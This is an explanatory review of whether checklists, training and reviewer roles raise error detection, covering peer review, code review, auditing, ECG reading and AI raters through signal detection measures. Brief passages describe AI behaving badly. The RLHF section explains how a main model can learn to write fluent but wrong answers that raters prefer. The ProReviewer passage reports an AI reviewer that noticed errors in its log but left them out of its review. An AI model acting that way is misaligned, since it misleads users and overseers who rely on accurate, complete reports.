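# Whether checklists, incentives and adversarial reviewer roles raise error detection

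## What counts as catching more errors?

Error detection means finding faults in work done by someone or something else. The people who do it, called checkers here, include scientists reviewing manuscripts, auditors going through company accounts, programmers reading one another's code, and doctors taking a second look at scans. They miss a great deal. Schroter, Black and colleagues reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008) that reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* found on average fewer than three of nine major errors planted in a test paper. According to an editorial summarized in the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review*, 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report. What can an institution change so that its checkers miss less?

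Institutions have tried at least five ways to catch more errors. A checklist targets attention by listing the points that a tired or hurried checker skips. Training targets skill by showing people what errors look like and urging them to doubt what they read. Payment for errors found targets effort. Appointing a devil's advocate, who must argue against a proposal whatever they believe, targets willingness to object, since someone with a private doubt may keep quiet where objecting is awkward. An independent second reviewer judges the same work without seeing the first one's verdict. This doesn't change how the first checker works, but it adds another person, who may miss different errors.

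To test whether checklists, incentives or adversarial reviewer roles work, researchers must count errors, but nobody knows how many an ordinary piece of work contains.

### Planted errors

A journal can count the errors its reviewers report but not the ones everybody missed. Researchers therefore plant a known number of errors in a piece of work and calculate the detection rate, which is the share of those errors that a checker reports.

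Software engineers in the 1970s used the same method, called fault seeding or "bebugging", and also used it to estimate how many real bugs remained. Suppose a tester finds 40 of 50 seeded bugs and 80 real ones. If real bugs are as easy to find as seeded ones, the tester has found about 80% of the real ones too, so the program had about 100 and about 20 remain.

The weak point in using artificial errors to measure detection is the assumption that they resemble real ones. The software study *Is mutation an appropriate tool for testing experiments?* compared artificial faults with known real ones. Faults generated by a program that made small changes to the code resembled the real faults, but faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect. A later and larger comparison, *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023), gives less reason to trust generated faults. It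 compared 32,002 of them with 144 real faults to see how far the tests that expose one kind also expose the other. Only about 10% of the generated faults were strongly linked in this way to a real fault, and about half of the real faults had no strongly linked generated counterpart.

A recent test of AI reviewing systems shows how much the choice of errors matters. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, listed 62 kinds of error in experimental psychology and planted 100 errors in 10 papers. The first set was useless because the systems caught almost everything. Litvak then made the errors subtler, partly by deleting text instead of altering it. In one paper, for instance, Litvak deleted the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main outcome. On the revised set, the best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30, and all seven errors that no system caught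 were omissions. A detection rate therefore depends on both the checker and the errors, so a finding that reviewers catch a third of errors applies only to the set of errors tested.

Planting errors also has a limit, however carefully it is done, because it can only show what checkers missed among the kinds of error that researchers thought to plant. *FLAWS* (2025), another test built on scientific papers, notes that fixed lists of error types can cover only a subset of possible mistakes. It instead uses language models to write errors aimed at each paper's central claims. This ties the errors more closely to the substance of the paper, but a person or a model still has to think of them.

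This limit is less serious when judging an intervention. If two groups of checkers look for the same planted errors and only one group has a checklist, the difference between their scores can be informative even if neither score would carry over to real work. The comparison fails if the researchers took the checklist and the errors from the same list. Checkers will then do well on the faults the checklist names, and the study will not measure how well they catch other faults.

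### Catching more by suspecting more

A checker who reports every item as faulty has a detection rate of 100%, so measuring error detection also requires the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound items that a checker wrongly reports as faulty. Signal detection theory combines the two rates. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard account.

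Each item leaves the checker with some impression of how wrong it looks. Faulty items look worse on average than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap, because some errors are well hidden and some correct work looks odd. The checker reports an error whenever the impression passes a certain level. That level is the threshold: how much suspicion a checker needs before reporting. Sensitivity is how well the checker tells faulty items from sound ones, whatever their readiness to object, and it depends on how far apart the two ranges lie. The usual measure of it is

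d' = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Thus z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) about −1. A d' of 0 means that the checker cannot tell good from bad at all.

A checker who flags 60% of faulty items and 10% of sound ones has a d' of 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.53. Suppose a manager tells the checker to be suspicious, and the two rates rise to 75% and 20%. The detection rate has risen by a quarter, but d' is now about 1.52. The checker objects more readily but is no better at telling faulty work from sound work. The table shows both cases for 1,000 items, of which 50 are faulty, along with a checker whose detection rate rises with no increase in false alarms.

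| | Before | Told to be suspicious | Better at telling faulty from sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| d' | 1.53 | 1.52 | 1.96 |
| Errors caught (of 50) | 30 | about 38 | about 38 |
| False alarms (of 950 sound items) | 95 | 190 | 95 |

Each extra catch in the middle column comes with about 13 extra false alarms, and the share of flags that are correct falls from 24% before the warning to about 16% after it. If a missed error can kill a patient, 13 needless second looks may still be worthwhile. Stanislaw and Todorov describe how radiologists were found to disagree about X-rays partly because their thresholds differed. The radiologists were then told to go through all the images with a low threshold first and re-examine the positive ones with a high one. An institution should still know whether its reviewers have become better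 at telling errors from correct work or have only lowered their threshold, because a memo is enough to lower a threshold.

Confusing the ability to spot errors with the willingness to report them can also lead to the wrong remedy. Factory inspectors often detect fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because they start to require stronger evidence before calling an item faulty, not because tiredness makes them see less well. A remedy for one problem would not fix the other. Similarly, a judge's instructions on reasonable doubt affect how willing jurors are to convict, not how well they distinguish the guilty from the innocent.

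People may catch more fake news because they have become better at telling it from true news or because they call more items false, so the number of fake items caught can't show whether they have become more skilled. Researchers disagree about which change *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* produce. These online games teach players the tricks of misinformation, and early studies reported that they made people better at spotting it. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalyzed five of those studies. Where the true and false items were comparable, players had become more likely to call everything false, including true news, and no better at telling the two apart. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*,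 then applied signal detection methods to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that such games and videos do improve discrimination. The larger dataset gives this finding some extra weight, but the question is not settled.

In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) separate out a further factor, the tendency to accept information that fits one's own views. A reviewer might likewise need more suspicion to object to a welcome conclusion than to an unwelcome one. If so, describing a reviewer by a single threshold is a simplification.

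The sensitivity measure d' is independent of the reviewer's threshold only if impressions of faulty items and of sound items both follow normal curves with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal spread particularly suspect, and researchers can't test it with simple yes-or-no verdicts. If they collect graded judgments ("certainly faulty", "probably faulty" and so on), they can get a better measure by plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at each threshold and calculating the area under the curve.

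A more common problem is that studies do not measure false alarms at all. Litvak did not, and acknowledges this. The original papers had flaws of their own, so a comment that matched no planted error might still have been right. The systems that caught more errors also tended to make more comments; the best made 512 and the worst made 125. This pattern could reflect greater skill or a lower threshold for commenting.

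One remedy is to include clean copies in the test. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, took 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning and made four versions of each, three with planted errors and one without. For most of the systems they tested, fewer than 10% of the flags raised on the clean copies were clearly false. That figure is a share of flags, however, whereas the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that get flagged. In the worked example, the checker starts with a false-alarm rate of 10%, yet 76% of its flags are wrong because sound items far outnumber faulty ones. For a manuscript, the share of flags may be the only figure available, since it is hard to count the sound items without first deciding whether an item is a sentence or a calculation.

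### From noticing an error to a better product

Even a perfect measure of detection would not show whether the work gets better. For the work to improve, the checker must notice an error and report it, the author or whoever is responsible must correct it, and the change must improve the finished product. That last step is not guaranteed, because a reviewer who rightly spots a weak analysis may ask for an unplanned one that makes the paper worse.

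A review can miss an error because nobody notices it or because someone notices it and doesn't report it. Most experiments can't separate the two, because the researchers see only the report, but AI reviewers that keep a log make the difference visible. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes such a system and its trial on 115 papers, each with one planted error. A detection counted only if the final review listed the error among the paper's weaknesses. The system scored 27%, and some of its failures were errors that it had identified in its log but left out of the review. People also leave out errors they have noticed, for reasons such as politeness, doubt or fear of looking foolish. A devil's advocate helps specifically with these unreported errors, but can do little about an error that nobody in the room has noticed.

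Other studies measure the quality of the paper after review. The randomized trial *Statistical reviewers improve reporting in biomedical articles* added a statistician to the review of some manuscripts and suggested reporting guidelines to the reviewers of others. Its main outcome was how much the paper's quality improved, which is what a journal ultimately cares about. But this outcome doesn't show whether the improvement came from errors that reviewers found or from authors taking more care. Cochrane, an organization that pools medical evidence, treats error detection and the completeness of the published report as separate outcomes in its review of training for peer reviewers.

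The studies below measured different stages of this process, and each is evidence about the stage it measured. A bonus that raises the number of reported errors may not improve the product if authors ignore the reports. A checklist may make papers more complete even if no reviewer notices anything new.

### Raters and reward models

AI companies depend on their own checkers, called raters. They pay these people to judge AI outputs, and use the judgments to train or evaluate models. Some raters grade one answer at a time, but raters often see two answers to the same request and say which is better.

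People are too slow and too expensive to judge every answer that a model produces in training. The usual solution is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes in three parts. Raters first compare pairs of answers. Their choices then train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer by predicting the ratings. Finally, the company trains the main model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The reward model stands in for the raters to reduce human input and so save money, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. Collecting the comparisons is still a bottleneck, according to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025).

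The link between scores and choices is a short formula. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), its predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a rater will choose either one. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices raters made. The reward model therefore learns what raters prefer, and learns what is correct only to the extent that raters prefer correct answers. If they regularly choose a fluent answer with a wrong figure over a clumsy but correct one, the fluent answer earns the higher score, and the main model learns to write more answers like it.

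The counterpart of a planted error here is the gold item, a rating task whose right answer the company already knows and can use to score its raters. The signal detection terms also apply to raters. A rater who grades single answers has a threshold, just as a reviewer does. But making raters more suspicious doesn't lower a threshold when they must choose between two answers, because the added suspicion applies equally to both. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that the share of correct choices in such a task depends only on sensitivity, provided the rater doesn't favor the first or second position. By their formula, the checker in the worked example would pick the sound answer over the faulty one about 86% of the time, both before and after the manager's warning.

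## Do checklists help reviewers, programmers and auditors find errors?

A checklist probably takes the least time of the five ways to catch more errors, since someone writes it once and each checker then spends a few extra minutes on it. Pilots use checklists to make sure they don't skip a known step. Someone checking another person's work for faults has a harder job, because at each item they must also judge whether what they see is right.

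Checklists have a mixed record at best in helping reviewers, programmers and auditors find errors. Reminder lists have led journal reviewers to ask for more missing details, but with little visible effect on the published papers. Programmers given a security checklist found about as many security flaws as programmers simply asked to look for them. In two auditing experiments, auditors with a fraud checklist were worse at recognizing a real fraud than auditors without one.

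### Reminding journal reviewers what to look for

A reporting checklist lists the information that a research paper must include. The best known in medicine is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), which covers randomized trials. Its items include how the researchers generated the random sequence that assigned patients to treatments, and who knew which treatment each patient was getting. Without such details, a reader can't tell whether the results could be biased. A related checklist, SPIRIT, covers trial protocols, the plans that researchers write before a trial.

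Two randomized trials, CONSORT-PR and SPIRIT-PR, tested whether a reminder to reviewers would make papers more complete. Seven biomedical journals contributed 754 manuscripts, of which 510 reported trial results and 244 were protocols. For a random half of the manuscripts, the journal emailed reviewers a list of the ten most important and most poorly reported items and asked them to check each one. The other half went through the usual review. The journals did not tell reviewers or authors what the study was for. Assessors then counted how many of the ten items each published paper reported adequately, without knowing which group the paper was in.

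The reminder made almost no difference to that count. Published trial reports covered 69.3% of the items with the reminder and 66.6% without it, and protocols covered 46.1% with it and 45.6% without it. Cochrane pooled the two trials and estimated a gain of two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of two points to a gain of six.

Ramirez, Chiaborelli and colleagues (2025), in *Do peer reviewers comment on reporting items as instructed by the journal?*, tested one possible reason, that reviewers ignored the email, by reading the reviewers' reports on 533 of the manuscripts. The reminder did change what reviewers wrote. At least one reviewer asked for clarification on 21.1% of the ten items when the journal had sent the reminder, compared with 13.1% when it had not. The 8.0-point gap shrank to 4.2 points when they counted only requests on papers the journals went on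 to publish, and to 2.6 points when they counted only requests that ended in adequate reporting.

Ramirez and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to journals rejecting many of the manuscripts and to authors meeting only about 55% of the requests on the rest. The first explanation is weaker than it looks, because their figures for published papers still divide by the items in all the manuscripts, including the rejected ones. The gap therefore had to shrink once requests on rejected papers dropped out. CONSORT-PR and SPIRIT-PR measured completeness only among published papers, so a comparison with them should divide by the number of items in published papers, as in the last two rows of the table.

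| | With reminder | Without | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items queried, all manuscripts | 21.1% | 13.1% | 8.0 |
| Items queried in published papers, as a share of items in all manuscripts | 11.6% | 7.4% | 4.2 |
| Items queried and then adequately reported, same divisor | 6.5% | 3.9% | 2.6 |
| Items queried in published papers, as a share of items in those papers | 20.5% | 13.0% | 7.6 |
| Items queried and then adequately reported, same divisor | 11.5% | 6.9% | 4.6 |

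Among published papers, the reminder had nearly its full effect on what reviewers asked for, and most of the loss came when authors revised. The remaining effect was 4.6 points, or just under half an item per paper. Even that may overestimate the improvement, because authors who received no request may have added some missing items anyway, and some of the queried items may have been adequate from the start.

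A gain of that size falls inside Cochrane's interval. The trials would have had trouble detecting it, because their designers had planned for a difference of at least one whole item in ten. The checklist may have improved the published papers slightly, so it is a little too strong to say that it failed. But Ramirez and colleagues doubt that a small improvement would justify the extra burden on reviewers.

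Reviewers who had the list also left many problems unflagged. In the reminder group, published trial reports still fell short on about 31% of the ten items and published protocols on about 54%. The average reviewer in that group queried 9.0% of the items, compared with 5.6% in the other group. For more than half of the manuscripts with a reminder, no reviewer mentioned a reporting guideline. An email is easy to skim, and the trials did not require reviewers to go through the ten items one at a time.

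The increase in requests could also include false alarms, because the main analysis counted requests for clarification whether or not the item was unclear. Some of the rise might come from reviewers complaining more readily about reporting. That would do little harm here, since an author can answer a needless query in a sentence.

### Checklists for authors, and someone to enforce them

If requests get lost between reviewer and author, a journal could give the checklist to the author instead. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested this at *PLOS ONE* with 1,689 manuscripts. The trial, known as IICARus, used ARRIVE, a reporting checklist for research on live animals. The journal told one group of authors that they must complete the checklist and give the page on which their manuscript dealt with each item. The other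 group submitted as usual.

No published paper in either group met the whole checklist, a strict standard that required a paper to satisfy every applicable item out of 38. Only one individual item improved. The share of papers describing how the animals were housed and cared for rose from 52.1% to 74.1%. Items that bear more directly on bias, such as whether the researchers assigned animals to groups at random, showed no clear change. The trial was large enough to detect a rise from 30% to 50% in a single item, so it could have missed smaller gains.

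The way the journal handled the forms probably explains much of this. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, so an author could write "page 6" beside an item whether or not page 6 contained the information. Manuscripts still went to peer review if their authors ignored two requests for the form.

Help with filling in the list doesn't seem to be enough either. Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, gave authors an online CONSORT tool to use when revising their papers. They compared 94 trial reports whose authors had the tool with 103 whose authors did not, and found that it had no positive effect on completeness. Over a third of the manuscripts dropped out of the analysis, most often because the participating journals had wrongly registered them as randomized trials.

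A small trial at *BMJ Open* had a much better result. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, studied 24 manuscripts whose authors had already submitted a CONSORT checklist. For half, a doctoral student who knew CONSORT well compared the checklist with the text on eight core items. The student wrote specific requests, such as asking the authors to name the exact method they used to generate their random sequence, and added an example of good wording for each. The editor sent these requests to the authors with the ordinary reviews.

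After revision, papers in this group adequately reported an average of 7.01 of the eight items, against 5.68 in the group with ordinary review. Adjusted for how complete the papers were at the start, the difference was 1.43 items (interval 0.31 to 2.58). Of the nine papers in the first group that the journal did not reject, six reached the maximum score.

The trial included only 24 manuscripts, and the journal rejected six of them before they could be revised. The researchers invented a final score for each rejected paper and gave higher scores to less complete submissions, because they reasoned that rejecting a badly reported trial is also an editorial success. The invented scores did not create the result, since the difference was larger, at 1.75 items, among the 18 papers that authors revised.

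It is less clear how much the checklist itself helped, because the papers with ordinary review also had a completed CONSORT checklist attached. The other papers were additionally checked by a trained person, who spent an average of 87 minutes on each one and whose requests arrived with the editor's decision. The earlier trial, which tested a checklist and an added statistician separately and together, likewise found no benefit from merely suggesting the checklist to reviewers. These results suggest that a reporting checklist works when someone competent has the job of applying it and the authors feel bound to respond. Hair and colleagues mention non-randomized evidence consistent with this. After ten *Nature* journals made a checklist compulsory at the first revision, their reporting improved more than that of comparable journals.

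These trials all concern missing information, which is only one kind of fault. A paper can fully describe a statistical analysis that was the wrong one to use. Full reporting makes such an error easier for a later reader to find, but a CONSORT checklist does not include a check for it.

### Asking programmers to look for security flaws

Experiments on code review measure error detection more directly, because the researchers know which faults are present and count how many reviewers find them. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them working software engineers, to review 160 lines of code that registered users on a website. The code contained two planted security flaws. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers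 can break.

The researchers randomly assigned reviewers to four groups. The first received no special instructions. The second learned that the researchers were interested in security problems and read a definition of a software vulnerability. The third got the same instructions plus a 22-item security checklist, adapted from one popular in the industry. The fourth got a seven-item version containing only items relevant to this code. Both lists had items that pointed to the two flaws, so the test conditions favored checklists.

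| Group | Reviewers | Found the password leak | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Asked to look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Asked, with the 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Asked, with the 7-item tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The request raised the detection rate across both flaws from 12% in the first group to 54% in the other three, a factor of about four and a half. Braz and colleagues describe reviewers who received it as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure compares odds, meaning the chance of finding a flaw divided by the chance of missing it.

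Neither checklist added a statistically significant improvement to the effect of one sentence about security, but the groups were too small to show that the checklists were useless. For the tailored list, the paper's regression estimates are compatible with anything from less than half to more than three times the odds of detection without it. The safer conclusion is that the sentence about security achieved most of the gain possible in this experiment, and that any further gain from a checklist was too small for the experiment to detect.

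The reviewers' explanations help to show why. Those without instructions often said they had been looking at other things, such as the code's readability, and a few assumed someone else would handle security. A one-sentence instruction to check security can fix that. In the checklist groups, the reviewers who missed the weak algorithm mostly said they lacked the knowledge. One had considered MD5 during the review and judged it a good choice. A checklist item that asks whether the program uses a strong algorithm is of little use to a reviewer who already believes it does.

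Of the 76 reviewers who had a checklist, 32 found it helpful, although ten of them said they could have found the flaws without it. Several said it prompted them to look at the code again. Others read it only after finishing their review, or hardly looked at it.

The experiment leaves open whether the request made reviewers better at recognizing flaws or only more willing to report them. Braz and colleagues analyzed whether each reviewer found the two flaws, but did not count false alarms. Almost no one in the first group spotted the leaked password, which suggests that most of them never considered it. If so, the request did more than lower the threshold for reporting a flaw. But reviewers primed to think about security may also have flagged harmless lines. The experiment also could not show whether concentrating on security made them miss other kinds of fault, because the researchers had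 deliberately removed those from the code.

### A list of questions or a way of answering them

Software researchers had been comparing ways of reading code and documents long before this. In the classic experiment, reported in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995), 48 graduate students inspected specifications, documents that describe what a program must do. Porter and Votta later repeated it with 18 professional developers in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*. The specification for a water-level monitor had 42 known faults, and the one for a car's cruise control had 26. All of these faults came from the original documents or from adapting them for the experiment, and the researchers planted none.

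The reviewers worked in teams and used one of three methods. With the ad hoc method, they searched however they liked. With the checklist method, they also had a list of detailed questions drawn from industrial checklists, such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" With the scenario method, the team divided the classes of fault among its members, and each member followed a step-by-step procedure for finding one class, such as inconsistent data types.

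Among both students and professionals, reviewers with a checklist found no more errors than those working ad hoc, while those with scenarios found more than either group. Porter and Votta think this is because reviewers with a checklist know what to worry about but have to work out how to check it, whereas those with a scenario have a procedure to follow.

The study's design limits its conclusions in two ways. The ad hoc reviewers also received a description of the types of fault to look for, so the study compared a short list of categories with a long list of questions. A group with no list at all might have done worse. The scenario teams, unlike the others, had both procedures and a division of labor. When all members of a team search for everything, they will find many of the same faults, so dividing up the search might have helped even without the procedures.

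Other comparisons of checklists with unaided reading disagree about the direction of the effect. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading*, Akinola and Osofisan (2009) found that student reviewers detected about 43% of defects without a checklist and 35% with one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Braz and colleagues cite another student experiment, by Oladele and Adedayo, in which the checklist group found more problems and raised half as many false alarms. We would expect this pattern if a checklist improved people's ability to tell good code from bad, but it comes from a single experiment with undergraduates.

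The advantage of step-by-step methods is also uncertain. Akinola and Osofisan describe a study of software design diagrams that compared using a checklist with reading from an assigned perspective, such as that of a future user. Checklists uncovered 70% of the defects, and reading from a perspective uncovered 69%.

A more recent experiment tried to use software to turn a checklist into a procedure. Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022), in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, hired 70 developers from an outsourcing company in India and analyzed the work of 67. Some reviewed code unaided, some used an 18-item checklist, and the rest used a "guided" version that took them through the code piece by piece, highlighting each piece and showing only the items that applied to it. Each developer reviewed one small change to a program and two large ones.

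Nearly all the reviewers did badly, with average detection rates across the three tasks of 7.0% for unaided reviewers, 9.7% with the checklist and 7.3% with the guided version. On the small task, the guided group did best, with 20.0% against 7.4% for unaided reviewers. The ordinary checklist group did slightly better on one large task, with 4.0% against 1.2%, and the unaided reviewers did slightly better on the other. Guided reviewers spent an average of 82 minutes in total, compared with 51 for unaided reviewers.

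These scattered differences don't support a firm conclusion either way. Most of the developers had little or no experience of code review, and 39 had already worked more than eight hours that day. When almost nobody finds anything, one method can't do much worse than another. Every defect had at least one related item on the checklist, so the experiment does suggest that a well-designed checklist cannot make up for reviewers being tired and not understanding the code.

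Only one of these code experiments reports both detection and false-alarm rates in enough detail to calculate sensitivity. In *Evaluating the Effects of Automated Test Results, Model Solutions, and Checklists*, Strickroth (2026) studied beginners in a programming course in Munich who reviewed one another's homework. Each reviewer had a checklist, a model solution, the results of automated tests or no help. Strickroth then ran tests to find out which programs worked.

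Students with a checklist recognized 45% of the faulty programs, compared with 33% for students with no help. But the checklist group also wrongly faulted 11% of the working programs, compared with 7%. Sensitivity (d') was about 1.12 with the checklist and 1.04 without it, so most of the apparent gain seems to come from students being readier to call a program faulty. The two groups had only four and five false alarms, and Strickroth found no significant difference between any of the kinds of help.

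Some items on Strickroth's checklists show the problem that Porter and Votta had described. One asked whether the program's checks on book numbers were correct and covered all cases. Students already had to answer that question, and the checklist gave them no method for doing so. A few students downloaded the programs, which let them run the code, and they recognized 71% of the faulty programs, while the other students recognized 32%. Running a program is at least a way to find out whether it works, though these students chose to make the effort and may simply have been better programmers.

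### Fraud checklists in auditing

Auditors have for decades used lists of "red flags", which are warning signs of fraud such as a manager under heavy pressure to meet a profit target or a company that keeps changing its lawyers. An auditor notes which signs on the list are present, then judges how likely the accounts are to contain a deliberate misstatement. That judgment should determine how thoroughly the auditor examines the accounts.

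Pincus (1989), in *The Efficacy of a Red Flags Questionnaire for Assessing the Possibility of Fraud*, gave practicing auditors one case that involved fraud and one that did not. Some used a red-flag questionnaire and some did not. Those who used it considered a wider and more uniform set of warning signs, but they did worse on the fraud case. The two groups performed about equally well on the case without fraud, so the questionnaire did not noticeably reduce false alarms either.

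Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools in a Fraud Setting*, found something similar with 69 auditors and a case based on a real fraud that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had pursued. Auditors who used a standard risk checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those without one. Because all the auditors assessed a fraudulent company, we can't tell from this result alone whether the checklist made them less able to recognize fraud or less suspicious of all companies.

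The same experiment tested a second kind of list, a standard program of audit procedures. Auditors who started from the standard program planned a less effective response to the fraud than those who had to design their own. This fraud called for steps that weren't in the standard program, and auditors who were given it may have stopped thinking once they had adapted it.

A red-flag list could do harm in at least two ways. It could draw attention away from signs that are not on it. It could also reassure auditors, because most companies, including fraudulent ones, show few of the signs on a long list. An auditor who has written "no" thirty times may give too little weight to two "yes" answers, even if those two are alarming. The second explanation fits Pincus's result well, since users of the questionnaire had considered more of the signs and still did worse at judging the fraud case. People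 who commit fraud also try to hide it, unlike programmers who make coding mistakes, and those who know the standard list can avoid the behavior it describes.

### Checklists for diagnosis

Doctors who interpret a test have a task between the programmer's and the auditor's. Nobody is hiding the fault, and medical textbooks list most of the features worth checking, but deciding what those features mean takes expertise.

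In *Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions*, Sibbald, de Bruin and van Merriënboer (2013) had fifteen experts read 18 electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity, under different conditions. When verifying their readings, the experts corrected more of their own mistakes with a checklist than without one. The researchers introduced the checklist at the verification stage because interrupting experts during the first reading may disturb a method that already works well.

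*Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation* (Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues, 2019), a later study, had less encouraging results. It compared two checklists. One warned doctors about biases in their thinking, such as settling on the first diagnosis that comes to mind, and the other prompted them to recall relevant medical knowledge. Forty junior doctors and 21 more experienced cardiology trainees each read 20 ECGs, half of them designed to mislead, with one of the lists or with none. The misleading ECGs produced more errors, but neither list significantly reduced the errors.

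The first list failed even though the researchers knew that bias was at work in those cases and had given doctors a list aimed at it. A doctor told to watch for hasty conclusions still does not know which conclusion was hasty. Staal, Hooftman and colleagues (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, combined studies of checklists and similar aids and found a small average improvement in diagnostic accuracy.

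### Do checklists narrow the search?

A common explanation for this uneven record is that checklists help people catch omissions that can be listed in advance but narrow their search for other errors, so that a reviewer with ten items to check looks for those ten and overlooks an eleventh problem. The evidence that checklists help with listed omissions is stronger than the evidence that they narrow the search.

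Checklists have most clearly helped reviewers find items missing from trial reports. A reader can see whether a paper states its method of randomization without judging whether the method was good. Reviewers queried more of these missing items after a reminder, and Blanco's specialist got most of them fixed. But listing a fault in advance is not sufficient. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, the tailored checklist gave the right places to look, yet about a third of the reviewers who had it still missed the weak algorithm, because recognizing it took knowledge the list did not supply. Whether a checklist helps seems to depend on whether the checker can answer its questions.

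Blanco and colleagues cite a survey in which some journal editors worried that requiring reviewers to check reporting items would narrow their focus, so that they would say less about a paper's importance and novelty. The results of the two auditing experiments are consistent with such narrowing, but reassurance would explain them equally well.

Software experiments that directly tested whether pointing reviewers to some faults makes them miss others did not find that it does. In the experiment by Porter and colleagues, reviewers who used scenarios were better at finding the faults their scenarios targeted and no worse at finding others. *First Come First Served* (2022), a study of how the order of files affects code review, describes another test, in which researchers showed reviewers a comment that pointed out one bug. The researchers expected the reviewers to look for similar bugs and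 overlook different ones, but the reviewers did not overlook the different ones.

Reviewers in these experiments could finish the short documents and pieces of code with time to spare. A checklist seems more likely to narrow reviewers' attention when time is scarce, as it usually is for someone reviewing a long manuscript in an evening, because time spent on the list leaves less for everything else. CONSORT-PR and SPIRIT-PR could have tested this on hundreds of real manuscripts, but their analyses covered only reporting items, so it is still unknown whether the reviewers who asked more about randomization and blinding also noticed fewer mistakes in the statistics.

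## Does training make peer reviewers and auditors catch more?

Many checkers given a checklist could not answer its questions. Training might give them the missing knowledge or make them more willing to doubt what they read.

Training has helped peer reviewers a little. *BMJ* reviewers who took a short course found about three of nine planted errors, while untrained reviewers found about two, and the difference later shrank to about half an error. In auditing, teaching people how fraud works and how to reason about odd figures has worked somewhat better than urging them to be skeptical. Few of these experiments checked whether trained people also raised more false alarms.

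### A short course for journal reviewers

The *BMJ* trial in which reviewers found fewer than three of nine planted errors tested the effect of training. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, randomly assigned 607 reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught package or no training. The full-day workshop covered what the journal's editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomized trial critically. The package covered the same material through exercises that reviewers did at home.

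Each reviewer received three test papers: one before the training, one two or three months after it, and one about six months after that. The papers were published trials of different ways to organize medical care. The researchers disguised them and planted nine major and five minor errors in each. On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors, with no notable difference between the groups. The table shows the results for the second and third papers.

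| Group | Major errors found in second paper (of 9) | Major errors found in third paper (of 9) | Recommended rejecting second paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 | 76% |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 | 84% |
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 3.37 | 92% |

On the second paper, untrained reviewers found about 24% of the major errors and trained reviewers about 34%, so even trained reviewers missed two-thirds of them. Trained reviewers did not spend noticeably longer on the review. The self-taught group's small lead over the workshop group may not be real. Schroter and colleagues suspect that some people in the self-taught group who never used the package also failed to return the second review, which would have left the keener members in the results.

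Training gave a smaller advantage on the third paper. Cochrane gives averages of 3.25 errors found by trained reviewers and 2.7 by untrained ones, a difference of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.90), which matches the results for the third paper rather than the larger difference on the second. The difference on the third paper was no longer statistically significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for each group's score on the first paper and for multiple comparisons. They reported that the evidence of a benefit had disappeared by the third paper, but the figures suggest that a smaller benefit remained.

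Trained reviewers found slightly more errors in the third paper than in the second, but the gap narrowed because untrained reviewers improved by more, from an average of 2.13 errors to 2.71. It isn't clear whether trained reviewers forgot what they had learned. Untrained reviewers may have caught up by learning from taking part. Or the errors in the third paper may have been easier for everyone to find. In that case trained reviewers should have gained as much as the others, and their smaller gain would suggest forgetting.

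Reviewers most often caught biased randomization, which is assigning patients to treatments in a way that can make the groups differ from the start. In a later analysis of the same trial, Schroter and colleagues found that over 60% of reviewers who rejected a paper had identified this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context. About four in five trained reviewers expected the course to improve their reviews.

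### Better reviewers or harsher ones?

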